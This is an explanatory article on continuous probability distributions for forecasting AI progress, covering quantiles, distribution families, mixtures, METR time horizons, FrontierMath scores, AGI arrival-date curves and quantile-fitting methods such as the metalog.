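# Continuous probability distributions for forecasts of AI capabilities and risks

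## What a continuous forecast says: densities, quantiles and standard families

A continuous probability distribution describes uncertainty about a quantity that can take any value in a range. It spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible values, with more where the outcome is more likely to fall. Forecasters of AI use such distributions for the scores models will reach on tests, the length of the tasks they will complete, the year a capability will arrive and the losses AI may cause. Most of these forecasters write down only a few numbers, but even a few numbers imply a distribution. The course notes *Common Probability Distributions* give the example of a forecast that tomorrow's air-quality index will be "around" 30, plus or minus 10. The forecaster puts most of the probability between 20 and 40, and if pressed might draw a bell curve centred at 30.

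### One belief in four forms

FrontierMath is a collection of research-level mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI models, and Tier 4 contains the hardest ones. On the prediction site Manifold, users trade on the answers to questions, and the prices serve as probabilities. Manifold's question *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* is about the highest accuracy that any AI system will have reached by the end of 2026. A trader had noted that the best result so far was 20 problems out of 48, or 42%. The second column below shows the prices around May 2026, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

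| Score | Probability | CDF at the top of the range | Average density, per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 30% | 1% | 1% | 0.0003 |
| 30–40% | 3% | 4% | 0.003 |
| 40–50% | 8% | 12% | 0.008 |
| 50–60% | 15% | 27% | 0.015 |
| 60–70% | 30% | 57% | 0.030 |
| 70–80% | 27% | 84% | 0.027 |
| 80–90% | 12% | 96% | 0.012 |
| 90–100% | 4% | 100% | 0.004 |

The point estimate from this belief is its median, 68%, meaning that the outcome is as likely to be above 68% as below it. (This figure and the others worked out here assume that probability is spread evenly within each range.) The median alone doesn't show how far off it might be. A credible interval shows this uncertainty by giving a range that the forecaster believes contains the outcome with a stated probability. Here the 80% credible interval runs from about 48% to 85%, with a 10% chance that the outcome is below that range and a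 10% chance that it is above.

The cumulative distribution function (CDF) describes the whole forecast, including the information that an interval omits. For each value x, F(x) is the probability that the outcome is at or below x. The probability of any range is found by subtraction, so the probability of a score between 60% and 80% is F(80) − F(60) = 84% − 27% = 57%. The inverse of the CDF converts a probability to a quantile (or percentile), the value below which that share of the probability lies. In the Tier 4 forecast, the 25% quantile is about 59%, the 50% quantile, or median, is 68%, and the 75% quantile is about 77%.

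The density, f(x), is the curve most people picture when they think of a distribution. The area under it over a range is the probability that the quantity falls in that range, and its height at any point is the slope of the CDF there. For the Tier 4 question, the density has a single hump between 60% and 80%, with a longer tail on the left than on the right.

All four forms describe what traders believed on one day, and that belief was soon out of date. The May prices gave a 16% chance to a score of 80% or more. By about June, traders in another market, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI*, put that chance at 98.9%. This alone does not show that the May traders were overconfident, since events with a 16% chance should happen about one time in six.

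### Height, area and averages

The height of a density is probability per unit of the score, so it must be multiplied by a width to give a probability. Between 60% and 70%, the Tier 4 density averages 0.030 per percentage point, and multiplying by 10 points gives a 30% chance of a score in that range. If the score runs from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 100, the average height becomes 3.0, which is too large to be a probability, but the width becomes 0.10 and the product is still 30%. The same multiplication gives a quick estimate for a narrow range, so the chance of a score between 65% and 66% is about 3%.

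The area under a density curve at a single point is zero. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that any exact outcome of a continuous question has a probability of zero, so the forecasting site scores forecasters by the density they gave to the outcome. Benchmark scores are discrete, but treating them as continuous is convenient. A test with 48 problems allows only 49 scores, about two percentage points apart, and a smooth curve is an adequate approximation as long as the forecaster's uncertainty is much wider than two points.

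The mean of a distribution, ∫ x f(x) dx, is the average of the possible values, weighted by density. The variance, ∫ (x − mean)² f(x) dx, is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the original units. The Tier 4 forecast has a mean of 66.8%, a variance of about 216 squared points and a standard deviation of 14.7 points. The mean is a little below the median because the distribution's left tail is longer.

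Quantiles are less sensitive than means to extreme values. If the 1% of probability below a score of 30% all sat at 0 instead of 29%, the median would not change, and the mean would fall by only about 0.3 points because a score cannot go below 0. A distribution's support is the set of values to which it gives any density. If the support has no upper limit, the top 1% of probability can contribute more to the mean than the other 99%, and some families have no finite mean.

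### Combining scenarios or people

A forecaster with two scenarios in mind, or an organiser who wants one curve for many forecasters, usually uses a mixture, which is a weighted average of densities: f(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …, with weights that add up to 1. The mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the separate means. Its variance is the weighted average of the separate variances plus the weighted variance of the separate means. Suppose one forecaster expects a score of 40%, another expects 80%, and both have a standard deviation of 10 points. The equal mixture has a mean of 60%, a variance of 100 + 400 = 500 and a standard deviation of about 22 points. It has two humps with a dip at 60%, so its mean is a value that neither forecaster thinks likely.

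In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) applied this split to forecasts from a panel of 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. One question asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The middle half of the mixture runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. Experts' doubt about their own answers accounts for 53% of the mixture's variance, and disagreement between experts accounts for the other 47%. The same answers give two other, similar ranges. Half of the experts' medians lie between 9% and 30%, a range that measures only disagreement. The median expert's lower and upper quartiles are 9% and 28%, but Murphy and colleagues warn against treating that pair as a typical confidence interval. "The experts' range" could mean any of these three, so anyone who quotes it needs to specify which.

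### The standard families

A family is a set of distributions that share one formula and differ only in the values of a few parameters. *Field Guide to Continuous Probability Distributions* (Crooks, 2019) catalogues over 170 named distributions, most of them special cases or limits of one another. Seven families are enough for many AI forecasts.

| Family | Density f(x) | Parameters | Support | Reading |
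|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 / (b − a) | limits a < b | a to b | Ranges of equal length are equally likely |
| Normal | exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)) | centre μ, spread σ > 0 | all real numbers | A symmetric bell with about 95% of the probability within 2σ of the centre |
| Lognormal | exp(−(ln x − μ)² / (2σ²)) / (xσ√(2π)) | μ and σ > 0, the mean and standard deviation of ln x | x > 0 | Right to within a factor, as the normal is right to within an amount |
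| Beta | x^(α−1) (1 − x)^(β−1) / B(α, β) | α > 0, β > 0 | 0 to 1 | A share or score; a hump, a slope or a U, depending on α and β |
| Gamma | x^(α−1) exp(−x/θ) / (Γ(α) θ^α) | shape α > 0, scale θ > 0 | x > 0 | For whole α, the wait for α random events that arrive at rate 1/θ |
| Student t | (1 + (x − m)² / (ks²))^(−(k+1)/2) / (s√k B(½, k/2)) | centre m, scale s > 0, degrees of freedom k > 0 | all real numbers | A bell whose tails grow heavier as k falls |
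| Power law (Pareto) | γ s^γ / x^(γ+1) | minimum s > 0, exponent γ > 0 | x ≥ s | Each doubling of x divides the chance of exceeding it by 2^γ |

B and Γ are the beta and gamma functions, which serve here only to make the total area 1. The medians, means and variances are as follows.

| Family | Median | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | (a + b)/2 | (a + b)/2 | (b − a)²/12 |
| Normal | μ | μ | σ² |
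| Lognormal | e^μ | e^(μ + σ²/2) | (e^(σ²) − 1) e^(2μ + σ²) |
| Beta | no simple formula | α/(α + β) | αβ / ((α + β)² (α + β + 1)) |
| Gamma | no simple formula | αθ | αθ² |
| Student t | m | m, if k > 1 | s²k/(k − 2), if k > 2 |
| Power law | s · 2^(1/γ) | γs/(γ − 1), if γ > 1 | γs² / ((γ − 1)² (γ − 2)), if γ > 2 |

Several of these families are special cases of others or approach them. A beta with α = β = 1 is the uniform distribution on 0 to 1, a gamma with α = 1 is the exponential distribution, and a Student t with very large k is almost a normal distribution.

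Two points of notation cause mistakes. In the lognormal, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln x, not of x, so a lognormal with μ = 3 has a median of e³, about 20. The exponent of a power law also has two conventions. Crooks uses the γ of the table, while the course notes write the density as C/x^α, so their α equals γ + 1. A "power law with exponent 2" therefore has an infinite mean if the exponent is α, but a finite mean if it is γ.

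The families differ most in their tails. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values keep appreciable probability. The lognormal, the Student t and the power law have heavy tails, and the normal and the gamma do not. *Common Probability Distributions* compares the heights of American men with share prices in the S&P 500 index. The 99th percentile of height is 191.9 cm, which is 1.09 times the median of 175.7 cm. For the share prices, which the notes treat as roughly lognormal, the ratio is almost 16. Even for height, the normal curve is wrong far enough into the tail, since it implies that no woman is taller than 6 feet 8 inches when in fact many are.

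### Three meanings of spread

"The spread of AI results" can refer to three different things, and a distribution that fits one may be badly wrong for another. All three appear in time horizon, a measure defined in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation organisation METR keeps up to date. METR estimates how long a skilled human needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and runs an AI model on them. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time t: p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b). The model's 50% time horizon is h, the task length, in skilled-human time, at which its chance of success is one half. It does not measure how long the model works, since models usually finish much faster than people do. The 50% is a success rate over tasks, not a forecaster's 50% quantile, though the two often appear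 in the same sentence.

The width of a forecaster's distribution reflects how much the forecaster knows about a single future number. The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. Her 80th percentile was a true value of around 40 hours, which she expected to be too long for METR to bound in practice.

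Results also vary from task to task, and that variation would remain however much a forecaster knew. METR's page reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A density for its success rate on a randomly chosen task would be U-shaped, like a beta with both parameters below 1, whereas Cotra's belief about next year's figure has one hump. Results vary even more between domains. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. In mathematics, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that the best single run had solved 29% of the problems, while 57% had been solved by some model at least once.

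Sampling error is uncertainty about a score that has already been measured. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the method, a hierarchical bootstrap. METR resamples its data at random, first families of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts. It refits the curve to each resample, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting estimates. The interval shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks were in the test. It doesn't include uncertainty about whether those tasks resemble real work, and it doesn't forecast the next model's performance.

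The calculation is shorter for a plain percentage score. If n problems are a random draw from a larger pool and a model solves a share p of them, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The three lower tiers of FrontierMath together have 300 problems, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), so a score of 40% has a standard error of 2.8 points. On Tier 4, which has 48 problems, the same score has a standard error of 7.1 points. A forecaster who predicts a published score has to allow for some of this sampling error as well as for uncertainty about progress. A narrow forecast of a score on a small test is therefore suspect.

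### Four kinds of quantity

Forecasts about AI mostly concern one of four kinds of quantity, and each kind puts its own demands on the distribution.

The distribution for a score between 0 and 100% has a support bounded at both ends, and forecasters sometimes overlook such bounds. On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, a strong human solution scores 1. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* averaged the estimated maximum for each problem to get a ceiling of 1.82. Some respondents to the survey had forecast higher scores and, judging by their written reasons, had probably never considered the limit.

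Quantities such as time horizons and company revenue can't fall below zero and have no fixed upper limit. Uncertainty about them tends to be more symmetric in ratios than in differences. Cotra's 15, 24 and 40 hours are lopsided as differences (9 hours below the median and 16 above) but nearly even as ratios (factors of 1.6 and 1.7). A lognormal with a median of 24 hours and σ of about 0.58 comes close to all three numbers. Its density peaks at 17 hours and its mean is 28 hours, so the "central" value reported for this forecast could vary by 11 hours, depending on whether it is the mode, median or mean. Her forecast of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI is $60 billion, $110 billion and $300 billion at the same three percentiles, which is lopsided even in ratios.

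A forecast of when an event will happen must also allow for the chance that it never does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports expert views on artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined roughly as a system that outperforms strong professionals at almost all non-physical work at a comparable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Conditional on that happening, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Someone who held exactly these views would give the event an unconditional chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and would not reach 50% until about 2057. The remaining 20% of the probability falls on no year before 2100. A bell curve over dates cannot represent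 the chance that the event never happens, because it assigns all of its probability to dates.

A forecast of harm can give its probability or its size. Cotra put the chance of an unrecoverable loss of control over AI by the end of 2026 at 0.5%, which is a single number rather than a distribution. A probability can have its own distribution when people disagree about it, or when one person is unsure of a rate. In Murphy and colleagues' panel, a quarter of the experts gave more than an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave less than 30%. For a bet on one event, only the mean of such a distribution matters, so a person torn evenly between 10% and 50% should bet as though the chance were 30%. The size of a loss, in money or lives, is open-ended, and its distribution often has a large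 lump of probability at zero and a heavy tail above it.

### Two ways of asking

Elicitation means asking people for numbers that describe their uncertainty. The quantile format fixes the probabilities and asks for values. Murphy and colleagues used it to ask for the best FrontierMath score at future dates, and each expert gave a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. The probability format fixes the values and asks for probabilities, as the Manifold market does with its ten-point ranges. Both formats yield points on the same CDF. The respondent chooses each point's horizontal position in the quantile format and its height in the probability format.

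Quantiles must rise with their probabilities, and the probabilities of separate ranges must add up to 100%, but hurried respondents can break either rule. Fixed ranges can also steer respondents, because whoever writes the question has already chosen where to make fine distinctions. Asking for quartiles avoids this, but half of the probability then lies outside the two outer answers, and respondents don't say how far it extends.

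Converting one format to the other requires a curve between the stated points and beyond them. Around June 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 96% chance that METR's time horizon would exceed 20 hours during the year. Cotra's earlier forecast stated no probability for 20 hours, but a straight line between her 20th and 50th percentiles implies 63% and the lognormal implies 62%, so the choice of curve hardly matters there. It matters a great deal at 100 hours. Two curves compatible with her three percentiles give very different chances of exceeding that point: 0.7% for the same lognormal, and 5% for a power-law tail starting at her 80th percentile of 40 hours, with γ = 1.5.

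## Choosing a family from how the quantity arises

One way to choose among the curves that fit a forecaster's percentiles is to ask what process produces the quantity, because knowledge of the process constrains the whole curve. If progress compounds, for example, the forecaster knows before stating any percentiles that the quantity cannot be negative, that its upper tail is longer than its lower one, and that uncertainty widens with time in a predictable way.

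### Sums, products and growth that stops

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent causes is approximately normal, provided that no single cause accounts for much of the variance. The course notes behind the air-quality example apply this to the errors of a well-engineered instrument. A good engineer would have found and removed any dominant source of error, so what remains is a sum of small errors.

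A lognormal distribution arises when a quantity is the product of many random factors. *Socio-economic inequalities*, a 2014 review of income and wealth from the viewpoint of statistical physics, gives a short derivation. A quantity that starts at x₀ and changes by a random multiplier ε in each period reaches x₀ε₁ε₂…ε_T after T periods. Its logarithm is the sum ln x₀ + ln ε₁ + … + ln ε_T, which is approximately normal, so the quantity is approximately lognormal. Suppose a quantity grows by either 10% or 30% each month, with equal chances and independently of other months. After a year, its median growth is a factor of about 8.6 and one standard deviation in the logarithm is a factor of 1.34, so the range within one standard deviation of the median is 6.4 to 11.4.

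Adding either a floor or a random stopping time to this process can give a power law instead. A floor does so when the multipliers shrink the quantity on average, because repeated rebounds from the minimum build up a power-law tail. *Socio-economic inequalities* describes a model of incomes by Champernowne in which the lowest income class acts as this floor. For random stopping times, *Generalised central limit theorems for growth rate distribution of complex systems* (2013) explains that exponential growth yields a power law if it lasts for an exponentially distributed time. If a quantity starts at s and grows at rate g for a time T, and the chance that T exceeds t is e^(−λt), then the chance that its final level s·e^(gT) exceeds x is (x/s)^(−λ/g). The exponent γ is λ/g, which equals the doubling time divided by the half-life of the growth. If something doubles every 4 months and has an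 even chance of stalling in any given year, γ is one third, and the final level has no finite mean.

Data alone are seldom enough to distinguish these families. *Convergent multiplicative processes repelled from zero* shows that a lognormal can look like a power law whose exponent changes slowly over the measured range. In the notation of the earlier table, the lognormal's apparent exponent at x is (ln x − μ)/σ². With σ = 2, it is about 0.6 at ten times the median and 1.2 at a hundred times. The best reason to reason from mechanism is that data from the measured range can't determine the distribution beyond it. But this reasoning also calls for caution, because the tail depends on a detail, such as whether there is a floor, that a forecaster of AI is unlikely to know.

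### Maximum entropy and the choice of scale

The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, requires less knowledge. The forecaster lists what is known and then picks the density with the highest entropy, −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx, among those consistent with it. Entropy measures how spread out a density is, and maximising it adds as little other information as possible.

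| What the forecaster knows | Density with the most entropy |
|---|---|
| A lower and an upper limit | Uniform |
| The mean and variance | Normal |
| The mean, and that x > 0 | Exponential |
| The mean and variance of ln x, and that x > 0 | Lognormal |

These results all follow from the fact that, when the averages of some functions of x are known, the density with the most entropy is the exponential of a weighted sum of those functions. Fixing the averages of x and x² puts a quadratic in the exponent, which gives a normal distribution. On this view, a normal can be the right summary of someone's knowledge even if the quantity isn't a sum of other quantities.

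The first row of the table has a problem, because a uniform distribution gives different probabilities depending on the scale. Suppose a forecaster knows only that a future time horizon will lie between 1 and 100 hours. A uniform distribution over hours gives a 9% chance that it will be below 10 hours. A uniform distribution over the logarithm of hours gives 50%, because 10 is ten times 1 and 100 is ten times 10. The forecaster could also use speed, the number of such tasks a person could finish per hour, which lies between 0.01 and 1. A uniform distribution over speed gives 91%.

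This is an old objection to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities one has no reason to distinguish should get equal probabilities. Equal ranges on one scale are unequal on another, so the rule gives three incompatible answers from the same ignorance. Maximum entropy has the same problem, because the scale determines which distribution has the higher entropy. When entropy is measured in hours, the uniform distribution over hours has 4.60 and the uniform distribution over logarithms has 3.83. In log-hours, the figures are 0.94 and 1.53.

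Jaynes replied that someone who knows nothing about the scale of a quantity should hold the same beliefs whether it is recorded in hours or minutes. Only a density proportional to 1/x, which is uniform over logarithms, has this property. It needs limits, because its total area is otherwise infinite, and the choice of limits changes the probabilities. With a lower limit of 1 hour, raising the upper limit from 100 to 1,000 hours lowers the chance of a value below 10 hours from 50% to 33%. Another repair measures entropy relative to a reference density, which makes the result independent of the scale. The forecaster then has to choose the reference density, and if only the limits are known, the maximum-entropy distribution is that same density within the limits.

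Forecasters of AI usually know something about how the quantity changes, and using that knowledge is more useful than claiming ignorance. They can spread their uncertainty over a scale on which the quantity changes at a steady rate. For a time horizon, that scale is roughly the logarithm; for a score with a ceiling, it may be the logit, which a later section covers. The choice of scale is then a claim about the world that evidence can count against.

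### Time horizon, a quantity that doubles

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 finding that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If growth continues at r doublings a year, the horizon after t years is 27 × 2^(rt) hours. A doubling every 3.6 months is 3.33 doublings a year, which multiplies the horizon by about ten each year.

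The doubling rate is uncertain. The LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, or 1.7, 2.0 and 2.7 doublings a year. Suppose, given this record, a forecaster's belief about next year's rate is normal, with a mean of 3.33 doublings a year and a standard deviation of 0.67.

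| Rate, relative to the mean | Doublings in a year | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below | 2.00 | 108 hours |
| 1 below | 2.67 | 171 hours |
| At the mean | 3.33 | 272 hours |
| 1 above | 4.00 | 432 hours |
| 2 above | 4.67 | 686 hours |

Successive values in the second column differ by a constant amount, and those in the third by a constant factor of 1.59. A normal error in the rate has become a lognormal error in the level, with σ = 0.46 after one year. The lognormal shape comes from a single uncertain number, the rate, and not from the central limit theorem. Because an error in a constant rate builds up in proportion to time, σ reaches 0.92 after two years. If the uncertainty came from independent monthly shocks instead, σ would grow with the square root of time and reach only 0.65.

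The symmetry depends on putting the error in the rate. If the forecaster is instead equally unsure in both directions about the doubling time, say 3.6 months plus or minus 20%, the horizon after a year runs from 185 to 485 hours, a factor of 1.5 below the centre and 1.8 above it, so the problem of scale returns in a milder form. METR's own estimates don't settle whether the error is symmetric in the rate or in the doubling time. For models released since 2023, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 165 days on its older tasks, with an interval from 129 to 211. That interval is almost exactly symmetric in ratios, but not in days or in doublings per year.

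The starting level is uncertain too. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate and the lower limit is less than half of it, so the error is asymmetric even on a log scale. Cotra attributes this to the test having too few very long tasks to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Errors in the human task times have a more symmetric effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler 2026) reanalysed the data with those times treated as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasters can largely ignore such an error when predicting METR's next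 published figure, because METR will probably repeat it, but not when predicting what models can actually do.

For that second purpose, even a factor of 2.3 may be too small. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that extrapolated METR horizons at 80% success were 33 times the horizon from work inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon from work inside Google. A lognormal fitted to benchmark results doesn't account for such a gap.

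METR's evidence that time horizon grows in steady doublings comes from comparing curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects a logistic curve, which would level off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing, but it notes that the early part of a logistic looks exponential. The growth is not an artefact of the method, because release dates play no part in estimating the horizons (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

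However, their reanalysis challenges the idea that equal ratios of human time are equal steps in difficulty. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI, where METR's method assumes a straight line in the logarithm. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are factors of ten. On held-out tasks, their estimates scored better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures they used. When they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time, the rescaled results almost matched METR's logarithmic chart. The logarithm has therefore been a fair measure of ability across the whole range, despite being a poor one within part of it. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that tasks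 longer than the present ones will follow the line. If the curve is flat somewhere above 27 hours, steady gains in ability would carry the horizon through that stretch very quickly, and the forecast for 2027 should have a longer upper tail than the lognormal in the table.

### Jumps, shared causes and tails

A lognormal built from many small multipliers assumes that no single one matters much. Progress on a benchmark may instead come from a few large advances, as on the MATH benchmark in 2022. Suppose that steady work adds two doublings a year to a 27-hour horizon, and that breakthroughs, each multiplying the horizon by a further eight, arrive at random once every two years on average. The coming year then has a 61% chance of no breakthrough, which would put the horizon near 108 hours, and a 30% chance of exactly one, which would put it at about 860. A mixture describes this belief much better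 than a lognormal with the same mean and variance in the logarithm, which is centred near 305 hours, where few outcomes would fall.

The record for time horizon gives this objection only modest support. ryan_greenblatt thought a jump was plausible in 2025, perhaps to 8 hours by August, as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Progress was faster than before, but he saw no very large jumps. By contrast, in a quick note from November 2026 based on a handful of points, the forum user dprkay reads METR's chart of Anthropic models as showing a substantial jump with the Mythos series, then a slope 1.63 times as steep. In Cotra's example, the best measured horizon went from about 5 hours to about 12 in two and a half months, but an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours is too wide to distinguish a jump from noise.

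Cotra also describes how the doublings might end. Projects that take a person months can usually be divided into shorter pieces, so a system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might complete projects of almost any length by delegating the pieces. She doubts this would fully work. But a forecaster who gives it even a 10% chance has a second scenario that no value of σ can represent.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. If one cause sets every month's growth for the quantity that grows by 10% or 30% a month, so that all twelve months are slow or all are fast, the quantity grows over the year by a factor of either 3.1 or 23. The spread in the logarithm is 3.5 times as wide as with independent months, and all the probability is on those two values. When the correlation is milder, only the independent part of the variation averages out, so the total takes its shape from the shared part.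 That shape could be normal, but the central limit theorem gives no reason to expect it.

Progress on different AI benchmarks plausibly has shared causes. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributes the speed-up to spending on reinforcement learning and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that spending makes up a sizeable share of the total. METR's November figure is still tenfold a year. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply because a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had too little early data for a firm conclusion. A forecaster who treats several coding and mathematics benchmarks as independent evidence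 is probably counting one cause several times.

Even where the causes are independent, the central limit theorem describes the middle of a distribution better than its tails. If a year's progress is the sum of twelve independent monthly gains, each with the same exponential distribution, the exact chance of a total more than one standard deviation above the mean is 15.6%, and the normal approximation gives 15.9%. At four standard deviations, the exact chance is about 85 in 100,000, but the approximation gives 3 in 100,000, which is too low by a factor of 27. The difference is small enough to ignore for an 80% interval, but not for estimating the chance of an extreme year, where the argument from mechanism seemed most useful.

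### Families for arrival dates

All these difficulties arise together in forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. A forum question, *What's a good probability distribution family*, asked which family to use for AGI timelines and offered the lognormal as an example. One respondent called the lognormal a good first guess but said its tails are too small at both ends, and listed three alternatives, each corresponding to a different account of how the waiting time arises.

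The Erlang distribution is a gamma with a whole-number shape k, which could represent the number of breakthroughs still needed. The Fréchet is the limiting distribution for the largest of many independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, and it would suit a case in which AGI arrives only once the slowest of many components is ready. The log-logistic resembles the lognormal but has heavier tails, and its CDF is 1/(1 + (x/m)^(−b)), where m is the median. The table compares them for a forecaster with a median wait of 10 years and a 75% quantile of 14.7 years, which an Erlang with k = 3 matches.

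| Family | Chance of arrival within 2 years | Chance of a wait over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Erlang, k = 3 | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Fréchet | practically 0 | 2.8% |
| Log-logistic | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Only the log-logistic raises the probability of both very early and very late arrivals. The Erlang raises the chance of an early arrival but lowers that of a very late one, and the Fréchet does the reverse. However, the log-logistic is also the hardest of the three to justify by how the quantity arises. Its main advantage is its shape, so a forecaster who adopts it for its tails is no longer deriving the family from the process. Another respondent's suggestion, a mixture of lognormals, is easier to justify. A forecaster who is unsure of σ, or of which scenario applies, already has a forecast of this form, and mixing narrow and wide curves with the same median thickens both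 tails.

A third participant argued that the probability of AGI grows exponentially, and proposed 10% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 99% by 2040. A critic replied that a cumulative probability can't grow exponentially for ever, because it can't exceed 1. But the proposed probabilities are consistent with exponential growth in the accumulated hazard, which has no upper limit. If F is the cumulative probability, the accumulated hazard is −ln(1 − F), which is 0.105, 0.69 and 4.6 at the three dates. It grows by a factor of about 6.6 every five years, or doubles about every 1.8 years. That fits the proposer's mechanism, in which risk is proportional to available computing power and computing power follows Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

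The critic's more serious objection is that nobody knows the growth rate, so the forecast should average over many rates. If the chance of AGI by 2035 stays at 50%, but the accumulated hazard doubles every 1.8, 5 or 10 years with equal probability, the chance by 2040 drops from 99% to about 79%. Both forecasts use the same mechanism, so the near-certainty came entirely from treating its one parameter, the growth rate, as known.

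The respondent who proposed the three alternatives doubted that the choice of family mattered much. They guessed that a forecast built from separate causes, such as hardware, economics and algorithms, would beat any simple family by only about 1 to 2 bits of logarithmic score. Each bit means giving twice as much density to what actually happens, so this is a factor of two to four. For waits of more than 40 years, the lognormal gives a probability of 0.7% and the log-logistic gives 1.8%, a difference of a factor of about 2.5.

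## Recording quantiles and fitting a curve afterwards

A second approach is to ask forecasters for quantiles and fit a curve to them afterwards. Someone asked for next year's best score on a test can usually give a middle value and a range, but few people could name a σ or defend one family of distributions against another. This approach treats the stated quantiles as the belief and the curve as a convenience added by the analyst. *Modelplasticity and Abductive Decision Making* (2022) recounts that the statistician Robert Winkler argued in 1967 that an expert has no "true" density for an interviewer to uncover, only a provisional one that will do for now.

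If that is right, a fitted curve should at least pass through the points the forecaster gave. An analyst with strong evidence about the process might override those points, for instance by imposing a normal distribution on a quantity known to be a sum of many small causes. Without such evidence, an analyst who fits a curve that misses the points replaces the forecaster's belief with their own.

The argument against exact fitting is that the answers are rough. *Modelplasticity and Abductive Decision Making* treats stated quantiles as a preliminary guess, prone to errors of judgement, and its method penalises complicated curves so that they don't follow every answer too closely. People also round to multiples of five or ten. A curve that exactly reproduces seven rounded quantiles may have bumps that don't reflect anyone's beliefs. Most surveys about AI ask for no more than three quantiles,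 and the danger is then small because a smooth curve can pass through three points without extra bumps.

### Curves that pass through the points

The simplest method joins the points on the CDF with straight lines, which makes the density constant between neighbouring quantiles. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix on the risk analyst Roger Cooke's method for combining expert judgements, chooses this density because it is the least informative (maximum-entropy) density that matches the quantiles. The density jumps at every stated quantile, which looks odd but does little harm. The outer limits are a bigger problem because the analyst has to supply them, and when the stated quantiles are quartiles, these limits determine how half of the probability is spread. Smoother interpolation replaces the straight lines with increasing curves, but it also needs a rule for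 the tails.

The metalog, which the decision analyst Tom Keelin published in 2016, covers the tails and the middle with one formula. The formula gives the quantile function, Q(p), which is the inverse of the CDF:

Q(p) = a₁ + a₂ ln(p/(1 − p)) + a₃ (p − ½) ln(p/(1 − p)) + a₄ (p − ½) + …

The first two terms alone give the logistic distribution, a symmetric bell with somewhat heavier tails than the normal. The coefficient a₁ is the median, a₂ sets the width, a₃ adds skewness and a₄ mainly adjusts the weight of the tails. Because the formula is linear in the coefficients, an analyst can match n quantiles by using n terms and solving n linear equations. With three quantiles at probabilities c, ½ and 1 − c, and L = ln((1 − c)/c), the solution is

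- a₁ = median
- a₂ = (upper − lower) / (2L)
- a₃ = (upper + lower − 2 × median) / ((1 − 2c)L)

For a quantity that can't be negative, the analyst applies the formula to its logarithm. Cotra's 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles for the longest time horizon by the end of 2026 were 15, 24 and 40 hours. Their logarithms give a₁ = 3.18, a₂ = 0.354 and a₃ = 0.049. The resulting curve passes exactly through all three percentiles and gives a 2.2% chance of a horizon over 100 hours, compared with 0.7% for the lognormal and 5% for the power-law tail.

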